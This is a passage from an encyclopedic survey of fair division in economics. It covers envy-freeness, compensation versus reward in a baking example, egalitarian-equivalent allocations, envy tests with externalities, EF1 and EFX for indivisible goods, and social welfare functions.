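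Olson defends the distinction with a requirement of mutual justifiability. Anyone who wants a better bundle at other people's expense must give a reason that no one who regards everyone as free and equal could reasonably reject. She thinks claims based on impersonal envy can meet this requirement but claims based only on personal envy cannot. Her standard demands more redistribution than Van Parijs's because it is satisfied only when people could choose all the bundles at the same time. But the standards don't compete directly, since Van Parijs's covers everything a person is endowed with, including talents, and Olson's covers work and pay.

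### Whether justice is about comparing bundles

Some critics object to comparing what people have at all. The oldest complaint is that people who demand equality are just envious. Jordan Walters notes that this complaint is common in politics as well as philosophy, and cites the American presidential candidate Mitt Romney's remark in 2012 about the "bitter politics of envy". But the complaint does not apply to the test, which an allocation fails if someone would prefer another person's share, whether or not they feel envy. A more serious worry is that the test makes one person's claim depend on what another has. If everyone is starving on identical rations, the allocation passes. Varian responded by also requiring efficiency, which prevents waste but does not relieve scarcity.

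Robert Sugden objected in 1984 that Varian had said remarkably little about why envy-freeness is desirable. One reason, on Kolm's reading, is that nobody had better options than anybody else. Another, from Dworkin, is that the price of each person's share reflects what the others give up for it. Neither reason applies without further argument when people cannot take each other's options, as with talents and handicaps.

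Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025), in *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, object that the test ignores what people owned at the start. In one example, two people with identical tastes start with the bundles (2, 1) and (1, 1). After trading they have (7/4, 7/6) and (5/4, 5/6), so the second envies the first. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues would count envy as justified only between people who started with the same resources, and every market equilibrium passes on that definition. But the result would pass even if the starting shares were unjust. Their objection is stronger when the first person has more because they worked harder, though a defender of the original test can count the work as part of the bundle, as Olson does.

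Philosophers such as Elizabeth Anderson argue that equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, not how they divide goods. Olson derives her standard from this view, since people who see each other as equals owe one another reasons for their shares. In *The Importance of What We Care About*, she rejects the defence of the envy test in Parr's *How to Identify Disadvantage* (2018) because it bases those reasons on each individual's own preferences, while she holds that everyone's preferences matter. Suppose Bob hates sewer work that others would gladly do for its pay. He is badly off by his own ranking, but the others can reply that they would accept the same job and pay. Their reply is persuasive if Bob could have had a different job, but much less so if this was the only one he could do.

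## Unequal talents and the egalitarian-equivalent alternative

An equal-income market passes the envy test because each person could have bought what the others bought. This argument can fail when people have to produce the goods they share, because nobody can buy another person's talent. In 1974 Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed that if some people are more productive than others, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free. Thomson considers this the main limitation of the test. Four years later Pazner and Schmeidler proposed a different test, egalitarian equivalence.

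### Why somebody has to envy somebody

Suppose Ann and Bob have no stock of food and bake their own bread, each working up to eight hours a day. Ann bakes 4 loaves an hour and Bob bakes 1. Ann also dislikes the work more, so she needs 3 loaves to make up for an hour of baking, while Bob needs 2. A bundle is now a number of loaves and a number of hours worked.

Ann bakes 4 loaves an hour, and an hour of work is as bad for her as losing 3 loaves, so it is efficient for her to work all day. Bob would bake only 1 loaf an hour, and an hour of work is as bad for him as losing 2, so it is efficient for him to rest. (In the only other efficient allocations, Bob works and gets no bread, and he would certainly envy Ann.) Ann therefore bakes 32 loaves, and the only open question is how to divide them.

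Ann will envy Bob's day off unless she gets at least 24 more loaves than he does, which is 3 for each hour she works. Bob will envy Ann if she gets more than 16 extra loaves, because he would rather work her hours for that much than take the day off. Every division therefore leaves at least one of them envious. If Ann gets 26 loaves and Bob gets 6, each prefers the other's bundle. In an economy without production, they could swap and both gain, but here Bob would bake only 8 loaves in Ann's eight hours, and the two bundles together require 32.

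An equal-income market doesn't help. Suppose Ann and Bob own equal shares of everything, including each other's time. Ann's day is worth 32 loaves and Bob's is worth 8, so each has 20 loaves to spend. Bob buys back his whole day for 8 loaves and eats the other 12. Ann would have to pay 4 loaves for an hour off that is worth only 3 to her, so she works all day and eats 20. She envies Bob, and would need 36 loaves to stop envying him. Dworkin's auction would have the same result if the survivors bid for one another's time as well as for the island's resources.

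If Ann and Bob each own only their own time, Ann eats 32 loaves, Bob rests and eats nothing, and Bob envies Ann. Varian suggested in 1974 that Bob imagine having to bake Ann's 32 loaves himself. That would take him 32 hours a day, so he would have no complaint. Pazner objected that this lets talented people keep everything they gain from abilities they were born with.

The conflict arises only with certain combinations of skills and tastes. If Ann needed just 1 loaf to make up for an hour's work, she could have between 8 and 16 more loaves than Bob without either envying the other. Thomson notes that the conflict disappears if everyone has the same skills or everyone has the same tastes. Thomas Piketty showed in 1994 that, at least when output is proportional to skilled work, it also disappears if less productive people always need more goods than more productive people do to make up for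 lost leisure.

It also disappears if people don't consume any of the inputs themselves, the way they consume their own time when they rest. Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, proves this for inputs such as raw materials, but argues that envy-freeness is the wrong test there. Suppose one person wants only the first of two goods and another wants only the second. If all the materials go into the first good, the first person can have the whole output. This is efficient, and the second person envies nobody, since the first person has nothing the second wants. Kranich objects that some of the materials could have been used to make the good the second person wants.

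### Compensation and reward

Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Compensation and Responsibility*, trace the difficulty to two principles that envy-freeness combines. The principle of compensation is that people with the same tastes should end up equally well off whatever their skills, because nobody is responsible for being born less able. The principle of reward is that people with the same skills should get no special treatment for their tastes, because they are responsible for them.

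Envy-freeness implies compensation because two people with the same tastes rank bundles in the same way, so if neither prefers the other's bundle, the two bundles must be equally good by those tastes. It also implies reward because if two equally skilled people did the same work for different pay, the one who got less would envy the other.

Suppose Fay and Gus join Ann and Bob. Fay bakes as fast as Ann but minds the work only as much as Bob does. Gus bakes as slowly as Bob but minds the work as much as Ann does. If we ignore allocations in which someone works for no bread, efficiency again requires the fast bakers to work all day and the slow ones to rest, so there are 64 loaves to divide.

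Compensation requires Ann to get 24 more loaves than Gus, who shares her tastes, and Fay to get 16 more than Bob. Reward requires Ann and Fay to get the same number of loaves, and Gus and Bob to get the same number. No division can satisfy both principles, because the gap between the workers and the resters would have to be both 24 and 16. The table gives three ways to divide the bread.

| Ann | Fay | Gus | Bob | What goes wrong |
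|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 6 | 6 | Fay gets 8 fewer loaves than Ann for the same work |
| 26 | 26 | 2 | 10 | Gus gets 8 fewer loaves than Bob, though both rest |
| 26 | 26 | 6 | 6 | Ann is worse off than Gus, and Fay is better off than Bob |

The first two divisions satisfy compensation, and the third satisfies reward. None of this involves comparing Ann with Bob, so the conflict would remain even if we ignored envy between people who differ in both skills and tastes.

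Fleurbaey and Maniquet doubt that compensation should take priority, because full compensation requires society to accept conflicting opinions at once. Gus and Bob, for example, have the same low skill but disagree about how much a skilled person's working day is worth. Van Parijs and others argue that society should instead apply one consistent valuation to everybody. The third division does this by pricing an hour of baking at 2.5 loaves. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's *Fair allocation with unequal production skills* (1996) likewise develops a class of rules that rely on a single set of reference preferences.

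Reward has its own weakness, as another example in *Compensation and Responsibility* shows. A person's welfare is their money plus the product of their background and their effort, each of which is 1 or 3. Suppose people from poor backgrounds get 6 units of money and people from rich backgrounds get 2, whatever their effort. Among those who make little effort, the poor have a welfare of 7 and the rich 5. Among those who work hard, the poor have 9 and the rich 11. The hard-working poor can complain that the same effort brings them less than it brings the rich because of their background, which they did not choose. A defender of reward can reply that the poor knew what their effort would bring.

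Other ideas of reward besides neutrality between tastes are also possible. In a third example, welfare is the sum of money and background, multiplied by effort, and there are 4 units of money per person. A neutral policy gives 5 units to the poor and 3 to the rich, so that welfare is 6 for those who make little effort and 18 for those who work hard. A utilitarian who wanted the largest total welfare, while ensuring that background made no difference, would shift money to the hard-working because each unit raises their welfare more. The two welfare levels would then be 3 and 27. Both policies neutralise background completely, but Fleurbaey and Maniquet found no philosopher who had explicitly defended the second.

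When welfare is measurable in money, compensation and reward are fully compatible only if talent adds the same amount to everyone's welfare, whatever their tastes. Skill in the bakery does not meet this condition, because being a fast baker is worth more to Fay than to Ann. Fleurbaey (2012), in *On Fair Compensation*, concludes more generally that when preferences differ, we usually cannot compensate people fully for unequal personal resources without also compensating them for something else.

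### Comparing everyone with the same bundle

In 1978 Pazner and Schmeidler proposed comparing each person's bundle with one reference bundle instead of with other people's bundles. An allocation is egalitarian-equivalent if there is some reference bundle that everyone finds as good as their own, so that by their own rankings they are as well off as if they all had it. Like the envy test, this uses only how people rank bundles for themselves, though a later section considers a version for people who care about others.

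We can find such an allocation for the 12 apples and 12 loaves of the first section. Suppose the reference bundle contains *k* apples and *k* loaves. Ann's utility from it is k^(2/3)k^(1/3) = *k*, and Bob's is also *k*. We therefore need an efficient allocation that gives them equal utilities. The familiar allocation of (8, 4) to Ann and (4, 8) to Bob does this, with both utilities about 6.35. Each of them finds their bundle as good as about 6.35 apples and 6.35 loaves. The numbers match only because both formulas happen to assign *k* to the reference bundle, so we have not assumed that Ann and Bob are equally satisfied.

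This allocation is also envy-free, but an allocation can be egalitarian-equivalent without being envy-free. Consider Ann and Bob in the bakery, without Fay and Gus, and let the reference be a day of rest with *k* loaves. Bob rests, so he should get *k* loaves. Ann works, so she should get *k* plus 24. There are 32 loaves, so *k* is 4, and Ann gets 28 loaves while Bob gets 4. Ann likes the two bundles equally. Bob would rather have Ann's, so the allocation is not envy-free, but it is efficient and egalitarian-equivalent.

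Egalitarian-equivalence always satisfies compensation, because two people with the same tastes who each find their bundle just as good as the same reference bundle must be equally well off. With all four bakers, a reference of 6 loaves and no work gives the first division in the table, and a reference of 26 loaves for eight hours' work gives the second. Neither division fully satisfies reward.

### Who gains when there is more to share

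The best argument for egalitarian-equivalence is that it can satisfy resource monotonicity, the principle that nobody should lose when there is more to share. Many people would accept this principle of solidarity, but equal-income markets can violate it.

Suppose Ann now eats only meals of 2 apples and 1 loaf, Bob eats only meals of 1 apple and 2 loaves, and neither has any use for leftovers. With 12 apples and 12 loaves, an equal-income market gives each of them 4 meals. If 12 more loaves arrive, bread is so plentiful that its price falls to zero, and each spends their whole income on 6 apples. That is enough for 6 meals for Bob but only 3 for Ann. Ann is worse off because she used to trade loaves for apples, and she can no longer get anything for her loaves.

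The problem also arises outside markets. Suppose a rule is efficient, satisfies solidarity and guarantees everyone a bundle at least as good as an equal share of everything.

1. With 12 apples and 24 loaves, an equal share gives Bob 6 meals and Ann 3. Together these use up all the apples, so the rule cannot give Ann more than 3 meals without giving Bob fewer than 6.
2. With 24 apples and 12 loaves, the same reasoning shows that Bob cannot get more than 3 meals.
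3. An economy with 12 of each could grow into either of these. By solidarity, neither Ann nor Bob can have more than 3 meals in it.
4. But 12 apples and 12 loaves are enough for 4 meals each, so the rule is not efficient after all.

Hervé Moulin and Thomson published this result in *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988). They also proved that efficiency and solidarity conflict with the requirement that nobody get more of every good than somebody else. People who always want more of each good would envy anyone who had more of everything, so no rule that always selects efficient, envy-free allocations can satisfy solidarity. According to Thomson, the conflict remains even if the guarantee is weakened so that the rule need only make each person as well off as they would be with 1 per cent of the total.

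Egalitarian-equivalence can satisfy solidarity if the proportions of the reference bundle are fixed in advance. When resources grow, the old allocation is still possible, so the reference bundle need not shrink and nobody need lose. For example, if the reference bundle always contains as many apples as loaves, Ann and Bob always get the same number of meals. They get 4 each both before and after the extra loaves arrive, because the 12 apples are only enough for 4 each.

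But Bob now gets fewer than the 6 meals he could have made from an equal share. We could restore his guarantee by giving the reference bundle the same proportions as the total, which would now be two loaves for every apple. Bob would then get 6 meals and Ann would get 3, so she would again lose from growth.

Solidarity also applies to talents. If Ann learns to bake 5 loaves an hour instead of 4, she and Bob have 40 loaves to share. With a day of rest as the reference, Ann's share rises from 28 to 32 and Bob's from 4 to 8, so both gain equally. Fleurbaey and Maniquet connect this kind of solidarity with John Rawls's idea that society should treat the distribution of natural talents as "a common asset".

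How much this counts against envy-freeness depends on people's tastes. Moulin and Thomson's proofs need people who, like the strict eaters, can hardly substitute one good for another. With the milder tastes of the first section, an equal-income market always gives Ann two-thirds of the apples and a third of the loaves, so both she and Bob gain whenever the total grows. In *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) study people for whom the value of an extra apple does not depend on what else they have. They use resource monotonicity to argue for the equal-income market and against the egalitarian rule in this setting.

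### Objections to the reference bundle

Egalitarian-equivalent allocations can leave one person preferring another's bundle, as Bob prefers Ann's in the bakery. Suppose we divide the original 12 apples and 12 loaves using a reference bundle with two apples for every loaf. Ann likes this mix more than Bob does, so she needs a better bundle to match it. She gets about 8.66 apples and 4.72 loaves, and Bob, who gets the rest, would rather have her share. With a thousand apples for every loaf, Ann would get about 11.5 apples and 10.3 loaves, which leaves Bob with almost nothing. This allocation is still efficient and egalitarian-equivalent.

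Choosing a reference bundle with the same proportions as the total endowment avoids such extremes. For two people with convex preferences, the resulting allocation is always envy-free. With three or more people, envy can remain. Thomson reports economies in which every efficient and egalitarian-equivalent allocation gives one person more of every good than another.

Another reply is that preferring someone else's bundle may not be a good reason to complain. In the previous section, Cara came to envy Dan after an exchange that left both of them as well off as before. Such an exchange cannot affect egalitarian-equivalence, because if everyone is indifferent between two allocations, either both satisfy it or neither does. This reply is strong when the envy is slight, but much weaker when Bob has half an apple and Ann has 11.5.

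Some critics object that the reference bundle is imaginary. Ann and Bob could not both have 6.35 apples and 6.35 loaves, because only 12 of each exist. Thomson answers that economists often judge a division by comparing it with hypothetical ones, as in bargaining theory. Others worry that an allocation could qualify even if it left everyone only as well off as with a bundle nobody wants. But such an allocation would usually be inefficient, and an envy-free allocation can also leave everyone no better off than with nothing.

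Choosing the reference is the hardest problem, because it determines how much each person gets. In the two-person bakery, a reference with no work gives Ann 28 loaves and Bob 4. A reference with eight hours of work gives Ann 24 and Bob 8, which leaves Ann no better off than if she rested and ate nothing. Each additional hour of work in the reference moves half a loaf from Ann to Bob.

Sometimes other principles determine the reference bundle. Bhaskar Dutta and Rajiv Vohra chose one good, such as money, and required that people divide it equally if there is nothing else to share. They also required that nobody lose when the set of welfare levels that society can reach expands. The only efficient rule that meets both requirements, apart from differences that leave everyone equally well off, is the egalitarian-equivalent one whose reference bundle consists of that good alone. This makes the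 choice of reference bundle less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the good.

To avoid favouring one reference talent, Moulin suggested in 1994 using each person's talent in turn and averaging the results. With four bakers, a reference talent as low as Bob's gives the first division in the table, and one as high as Ann's gives the second. The average gives Ann 28 loaves, Fay 24, Gus 4 and Bob 8. Each person is as well off as the other person with the same tastes, so compensation still holds. But Ann gets 4 more loaves than Fay for the same work, and Bob gets 4 more than Gus for the same rest. Averaging spreads the departure from reward over both pairs without removing it. The choice of reference also matters in the section on ranking allocations without comparing utilities.

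## Envy tests when people care about what others receive

The standard envy test assumes that Ann can compare her bundle with Bob's without knowing what everyone else would receive. If she also cares about Bob's share, whether she would prefer his (4, 8) to her (8, 4) may depend on whether he would get (8, 4) in return or keep (4, 8). An envy test for such people therefore has to specify the two whole allocations being compared.

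### Swapping places or copying a bundle

Thomson lists four ways to test for envy when people care about what others receive. We could check whether Ann would be better off if she and Bob swapped bundles, if she received a copy of his, if he received a copy of hers, or if everyone's bundles were reshuffled in some other way. Making the copies would usually require goods that don't exist. A reshuffle might leave Ann with the bundle she already has, and her view of it would then be an opinion about how other people should divide their goods, not envy.

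An allocation passes the swap test if nobody prefers the whole allocation that would result from trading places with another person. In Foley's original 1967 wording, which matches this test, each person imagines changing places with every other, and "if no one is willing to change, the allocation is equitable". When people care only about their own bundles, the swap test is the same as envy-freeness.

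Kolm (1995), in *The Economics of Social Sentiments*, proposed a different test. Ann compares a society in which everybody has her bundle with one in which everybody has Bob's. The allocation passes if nobody making such a comparison prefers the society in which everybody has the other person's bundle.

The two tests can require different divisions of the same goods. Suppose Ann and Bob share $3 and two equally comfortable cars, one of them showy. Each person's utility is their money, plus 3 if they own the only showy car. If Ann has the showy car, the swap test requires Bob to get all $3. Under Kolm's test they must each get $1.50, because a showy car is worth nothing extra when everybody has one. Ann's utility is then 4.50 and Bob's is 1.50, so he would prefer to trade places with her. A defender of Kolm's test could reply that society doesn't owe Bob compensation for lacking a car whose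 extra value depends on other people lacking it.

Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, prefers Foley's swap test to Kolm's test for two reasons. Kolm's test requires people to rank allocations that cannot occur, such as one in which every flatmate has the same room. Kolm's test also does not give people equal opportunities. Suppose the list of bundles is fixed and each person chooses a place on it. If an allocation passes the swap test, everyone can choose the bundle they already have. With the cars and $1.50 each, however, both Ann and Bob would choose the showy car.

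### Objects, people and a sum of money

Velez studies *n* people who share *n* objects and a sum of money *M*. Each person receives one object, and their amounts of money add up to *M*. Examples include an employer allocating tasks and salaries, and heirs dividing an estate. When flatmates divide rooms and rent, *M* is negative. People have complete and transitive preferences over whole allocations, and Velez makes three further assumptions.

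*Continuity.* Tiny changes in the amounts of money never reverse a strict preference.

*Anonymous externalities.* Ann may care what other people have, but not which of them has it, so she is indifferent if Bob and Cara swap bundles.

*Compensation.* If Ann has an object and no money, then however the others divide the money, there is someone with a positive amount whose place she would be at least as happy to take. This holds only if there is enough money and Ann cares enough about it.

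Velez proves that if preferences are continuous and anonymous, and at least *n* − 1 people satisfy the compensation assumption, some allocation passes the swap test without giving anyone a negative amount of money. The assumption can fail for one person because that person can be given the object that no sum of money would make up for missing.

The proof is easiest to picture with three people.

1. Each point in a triangle represents a way of attaching the money to the three objects. At a corner of the triangle, one object carries all the money, and at the centre each carries a third.
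2. Cut the triangle into many small ones, and label their corners so that each small triangle has one corner for Ann, one for Bob and one for Cara.
3. At each corner, ask the person named there which object they would choose, given the money attached to it. They can answer because, with anonymous externalities, once the three bundles are fixed it matters to them only which one they have.
4. By the compensation assumption, people can always choose an object that carries some money. A result in combinatorics called Sperner's lemma then guarantees that in some small triangle the three people choose three different objects.
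5. Repeat this with smaller and smaller triangles, and a sequence of them closes in on a single division of the money. By continuity, each person can then have an object they like best, so nobody wants to swap.

Without anonymity, the theorem can fail. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara share three rooms, one with a balcony. Cara cares only about money. The balcony is worth 1 to Bob. Ann doesn't value it, but she loses 2 if Bob has it, because he smokes there. Then no allocation passes the test, however much money there is. If one did, Cara would have at least as much money as anyone else, and Ann would have as much as Cara, since otherwise Ann would want to swap with her. Bob would have the balcony, since otherwise he would want to swap with whoever did. He would also have at most 1 less than Ann, since otherwise he would want to swap with her. But then Ann would want to swap with Bob, giving up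 at most 1 to avoid a loss of 2.

### Two rooms and one rent

Ann and Bob rent a flat for 1,000 a month. Ann values the large room at 900 and the small one at 600, while Bob values them at 700 and 600. Both dislike inequality in the way Fehr and Schmidt proposed, where α measures how much a person dislikes being behind and β how much they dislike being ahead. Each compares what their own room is worth to them, minus their rent, with what the other's room is worth to them, minus the other's rent.

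If Ann has the large room and pays *d* more than Bob, she is ahead of him by *g* = 300 − *d* by her own valuation. If *g* is positive, swapping would cost her *g*, end her loss of β*g* from being ahead, and add a loss of α*g* from being behind. Her total loss would be (1 + α − β)*g*, which is positive because β is below 1, so she doesn't want to swap. If *g* is negative, she wants to swap. Ann therefore accepts any difference up to 300, and by the same reasoning Bob accepts any difference of at least 100.

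Giving Ann the large room passes the envy test if she pays between 550 and 650, whatever α and β are. The range is the same for selfish tenants. Bob can't have the large room, because Ann would want to swap unless he paid at least 300 more than her, and he would want to swap if he paid over 100 more.

Every allocation that passes the envy test is also the outcome of an equal-income market. If Ann pays 600 for the large room and Bob pays 400 for the small one, it is as if each owed 400 and could pay 200 more for the large room. Velez proves this for any number of people with anonymous externalities. It holds because each person takes exactly one object, so a market can offer exactly the bundles in the allocation. With divisible goods, many envy-free allocations are not market outcomes.

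Inequality aversion does affect which of these rents are efficient.

| Ann pays | Bob pays | Ann's utility if her β is 0.3 | Ann's utility if her β is 0.6 | Bob's utility (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 450 | 290 | 230 | 150 |
| 600 | 400 | 270 | 240 | 170 |
| 650 | 350 | 250 | 250 | 190 |

With a β of 0.3, Ann loses whenever Bob gains, so all three rows are efficient. With a β of 0.6, both prefer that Ann pay 650, so the first two rows pass the swap test but are inefficient. Velez proves that when people value money at a constant rate, as here, every allocation that passes is efficient if everyone's β is below (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is one half for two people. The richest members of a society start to want a tax on themselves at the same threshold. If the value of money varies, Velez can guarantee efficiency only for a narrower range of β.

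Other kinds of concern do change which rents pass the test. Suppose Bob is selfish and Ann adds half of his net value, by his own valuation, to hers. She would not want to swap even if she paid 750 and he paid 250. Swapping would gain her 200 but cost him 400, and half of his loss cancels her gain. If she were spiteful and subtracted half of Bob's net value, she would want to swap as soon as she paid more than about 617. The test therefore allows a higher rent for Ann if she is generous than if she is spiteful. Fleurbaey's reason for leaving out such feelings, that shares should not depend on who happens to be benevolent, applies here.

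### When no passing allocation is efficient

Velez also constructs a case with three people in which no allocation both passes the swap test and is efficient. There is no money to hand out, but people can pay one another. Whoever has the third object cares only about their own money. Whoever has one of the first two also gains as much as the holder of the other pays, up to a dollar. The only allocations that pass the test are those in which nobody pays anything. But if the holders of the first two objects each paid 50 cents to the holder of the third, they would break even and the third holder would gain a dollar.

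Conflicts of this kind cannot occur if each person's money matters more to that person than to everyone else together. Velez gives the example of irrigating *n* fields when some of the water given to one field runs into others. If there is enough water, and every field's holder benefits from less than 1/(*n* − 1) of each unit that another field receives, some allocations pass the swap test and all that pass are efficient. With three fields, the limit is half of each unit.

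### Goods that nobody can split

Indivisible goods are much harder to divide without money to even things out. If Ann and Bob both want the only piano, one of them will envy the other. Economists and computer scientists therefore use weaker tests, first developed for people who care only about their own bundles.

An allocation is envy-free up to one good, or EF1, if whenever one person envies another, removing some single good from the envied bundle would end the envy. It is envy-free up to any good, or EFX, if the envy would end whichever single good is removed. Suppose Ann and Bob each value a piano at 10 and a lamp and a chair at 1 each. If Bob gets the piano and the lamp and Ann gets the chair, the allocation is EF1, because Ann would not envy Bob if the piano were removed from his bundle. It is not EFX, because she would still envy him if only the lamp were removed. If Bob gets only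 the piano and Ann gets the lamp and the chair, the allocation is both EF1 and EFX.

EF1 allocations exist whenever extra goods never make a bundle worse. We can hand out the goods one at a time, always to a person nobody envies. If everybody is envied by somebody, there is a circle of envy, as in the section on envy-freeness, and exchanging bundles around it makes everyone in it better off. If anyone envies a person who has just received a good, removing that good would end the envy.

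Whether EFX allocations always exist was one of the best-known open questions in the field until *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) gave a counterexample with three people and eight goods. The goods are two each of types A, B and C, plus *x* and *y*. Each person has one of the three types as their own and judges a bundle by the best pair in it. They like their own type with *y* best, then the other two types together, then their own type with *x*. Apart from relabelling, only one division is then EFX. The first person gets an A and *y*, the second gets a B, both Cs and *x*, and the third gets an A and a B. The paper then changes the first person's values so that they prefer a B, a C and *x* to any pair. They now envy the second person even after a C is removed from that person's bundle, and since the change creates no new EFX division, none exists.

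The counterexample works even when extra goods add less and less value to a bundle. Akrami and colleagues found a counterexample with a computer search, then wrote a proof that can be checked by hand. They also proved that eight is the smallest number of goods for which EFX can fail with three people. Leaving at most one good unassigned is always enough to achieve EFX for three people.

It is still unknown whether an EFX allocation always exists for four or more people with additive values, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods. For three people with additive values, one always exists. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation and Two Compatible Valuations* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to more general values, provided that two of the three people never rank two splits of the same goods in opposite ways, with one preferring both parts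 of the first split to both parts of the second and the other preferring the reverse. For chores, *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) shows that an EFX allocation may not exist with any number of people from four up, even when values are additive.

EF1 is also easier than EFX to combine with efficiency. According to *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (2026), an allocation that is both EF1 and Pareto efficient always exists when values are additive, but may not exist otherwise. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) gives an example with four people and eight goods in which everyone values every good, but no EFX allocation is efficient.

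### When removing a good makes envy worse

*Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2023) adapts EF1 and EFX to people who also care who gets the other goods. Each person values each good differently depending on who owns it, and envies another person if swapping bundles would make the envious person better off. Removing a good from the envied bundle may then increase the envy. Suppose a piano is worth 5 to Ann when she has it and 10 when Bob plays it for her. Removing it from his bundle takes away a reason for her not to swap. Aziz and colleagues therefore require only that every removal that reduces the envy must end it.

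On this definition, an EFX allocation always exists for two people. Ann splits the goods between herself and an imaginary copy of herself so that she would accept either part, and Bob chooses. With three people, an EFX allocation may not exist. For example, there is none when Ann, Bob and Cara divide six ordinary goods and a business licence with the following values. Each person values an ordinary good 5 more when they have it than when someone else does. Ann values the licence 1 more when she has it than when someone else does. Bob and Cara are rivals, and each values having the licence 8 more than Ann having it and 24 more than the rival having it.

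Suppose Ann gets the licence. If she has at most one ordinary good, Bob or Cara has at least three, and Ann would still envy that person if one ordinary good were removed. If she has two or more, Bob or Cara has at most two and would still envy Ann if one ordinary good were removed.

Suppose instead that Bob gets the licence. If he also has an ordinary good, Cara needs at least four more ordinary goods than he has, which leaves none for Ann, who then envies Cara. If he has only the licence, he envies Ann too much if she has more than two ordinary goods. If she has two or fewer, Cara has at least four, and Ann envies her too much. The same reasoning applies if Cara gets the licence. But giving Ann the licence and everyone two ordinary goods is EF1, because Bob and Cara would stop envying Ann if the licence were removed.

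Aziz and colleagues also proved that EF1 allocations exist for three people if all values are 0 or 1 and nobody would rather see a good go to someone else. They left open whether EF1 is always possible with externalities. The step in which people in a circle exchange bundles no longer works, because the exchange can create new envy. For example, Ann may not mind Cara having a bundle but resent Bob having it.

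Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*, settled the question for large groups. They proved that, for *n* people, some allocation always exists in which removing a number of goods proportional to √*n* ends each person's envy of any other. They also proved that no guarantee can grow more slowly than √*n*, even if all values are 0 or 1. EF1 therefore fails in some cases, but their proof shows this only for groups of more than 18,000 people, and nobody has yet described a small example. EF1 may still always be possible in groups the size of the families and flats in which people usually divide indivisible goods.

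### People who accept a smaller share for the common good

In *Dividing Indivisible Items for the Benefit of All*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2025) consider a laboratory director who wants to allocate new equipment where it will do the most good. Each member has their own valuation of the items, and the director estimates how much the laboratory would benefit from giving each item to each member. Suppose there are two items, and the laboratory would gain 10 from each if Bill had it but only 1 if Joe did. The director maximises the benefit by giving both to Bill. But if Joe values both items, this allocation is not even envy-free up to one item (EF1), because he would still envy Bill if one item were removed from Bill's share.

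If the members ignore the benefit to the laboratory, finding out whether a benefit-maximising allocation can also be EF1 is NP-hard, even if all the numbers are 0 or 1. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Socially aware members tolerate envying a bundle if they would do no more good with it, so Joe accepts the director's decision. If everyone is socially aware, an allocation that maximises the benefit and is fair by this standard always exists, and the director can find one quickly.

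Deligkas and colleagues show that this guarantee fails if even one member is unaware, and that the problem becomes NP-hard again even with two people. The guarantee also fails if people are only partly aware, for example if they accept an unfair share only when the other person's advantage in benefit is large enough.

The result also depends on a weaker idea of fairness, because social awareness removes Joe's objection without giving him anything. Joe might accept that Bill makes better use of the equipment and still think he should get something, particularly if he is no more to blame for his lack of skill than Bob was for being a slow baker.

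## Social welfare functions, inequality and fair chances

Envy tests and egalitarian-equivalence only accept or reject an allocation, so they cannot help a government choose between two budgets that both fail. Economists rank such options with social welfare functions, which combine numbers for each person's well-being into one number for society. Abram Bergson introduced them in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed them in the following decade.

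In a society written (4, 20), Ann's well-being is 4 and Bob's is 20. The alternative is (10, 10). Each number describes how well that person's own life is going. A later section discusses whether the numbers should also reflect feelings about other people.

### Three ways of combining well-being

The utilitarian rule adds up people's levels of well-being. A prioritarian rule first applies a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, to each level and then adds up the results, so a gain of a given size counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Leximin compares the worst-off person in each society, then the next worst-off if those two are equally well off, and so on.

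| Rule | (10, 10) | (4, 20) | Better society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: sum | 20 | 24 | (4, 20) |
| Prioritarian: sum of square roots | 6.32 | 6.47 | (4, 20) |
| Prioritarian: sum of logarithms | 4.61 | 4.38 | (10, 10) |
| Leximin: worst-off level | 10 | 4 | (10, 10) |

Two prioritarians can therefore disagree. Economists often describe the range of these views with one formula, the sum of U^(1−ε)/(1−ε), where U is a person's well-being and ε measures aversion to inequality. An ε of 0 ranks societies by the sum of well-being, 0.5 by the sum of its square roots and 1, by convention, by the sum of its logarithms. As ε grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters. The ranking of these two societies switches at an ε of about 0.65.

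A utilitarian would judge (4, 20) exactly as good as an equal society with 12 each. The equivalent is about 10.5 each with square roots and about 8.9 each with logarithms. Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson measured inequality by how far this equal amount falls short of the average, as a percentage. Here the shortfall is 13 per cent with square roots and 25 per cent with logarithms.

Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, a transfer of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one reduces inequality and improves society if the total stays the same and the giver does not end up below the receiver. For example, moving from (4, 20) to (6, 18) is an improvement under leximin and under any social welfare function that sums a strictly concave function of each person's well-being. Utilitarianism ranks the two distributions equally.

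Utilitarians can still favour redistributing *income*, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person. Sen (1974) considered how to divide a cake among people whose welfare rises ever more slowly with their share. If everyone gets the same welfare from the same share, the utilitarian rule and the rule of maximising the lowest welfare both divide it equally. But suppose there are 100 units to share, Ann's welfare is the square root of her share, and Bob has a disability that halves the welfare he gets from any share. Total welfare is highest when Ann has 80 and Bob 20. For them to be equally well off, Ann must get 20 and Bob 80. The sum of the logarithms of their welfare is highest with 50 each. Critics often object that utilitarianism gives people like Bob less because of their disability.

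### What each rule requires us to measure

Leximin requires only that we can tell who is better off than whom. If we replaced every level with its logarithm, the worst-off person would still be the worst-off. The utilitarian rule requires comparisons of gains and losses, but the scale can start anywhere. Prioritarian rules usually require comparisons of levels and of gains and losses, along with a meaningful zero. If we added 6 to everybody's level, the societies (10, 10) and (4, 20) would become (16, 16) and (10, 26). The sum of logarithms is higher for the equal society before the change and for the unequal one after it. The sum and leximin would rank the societies as before.

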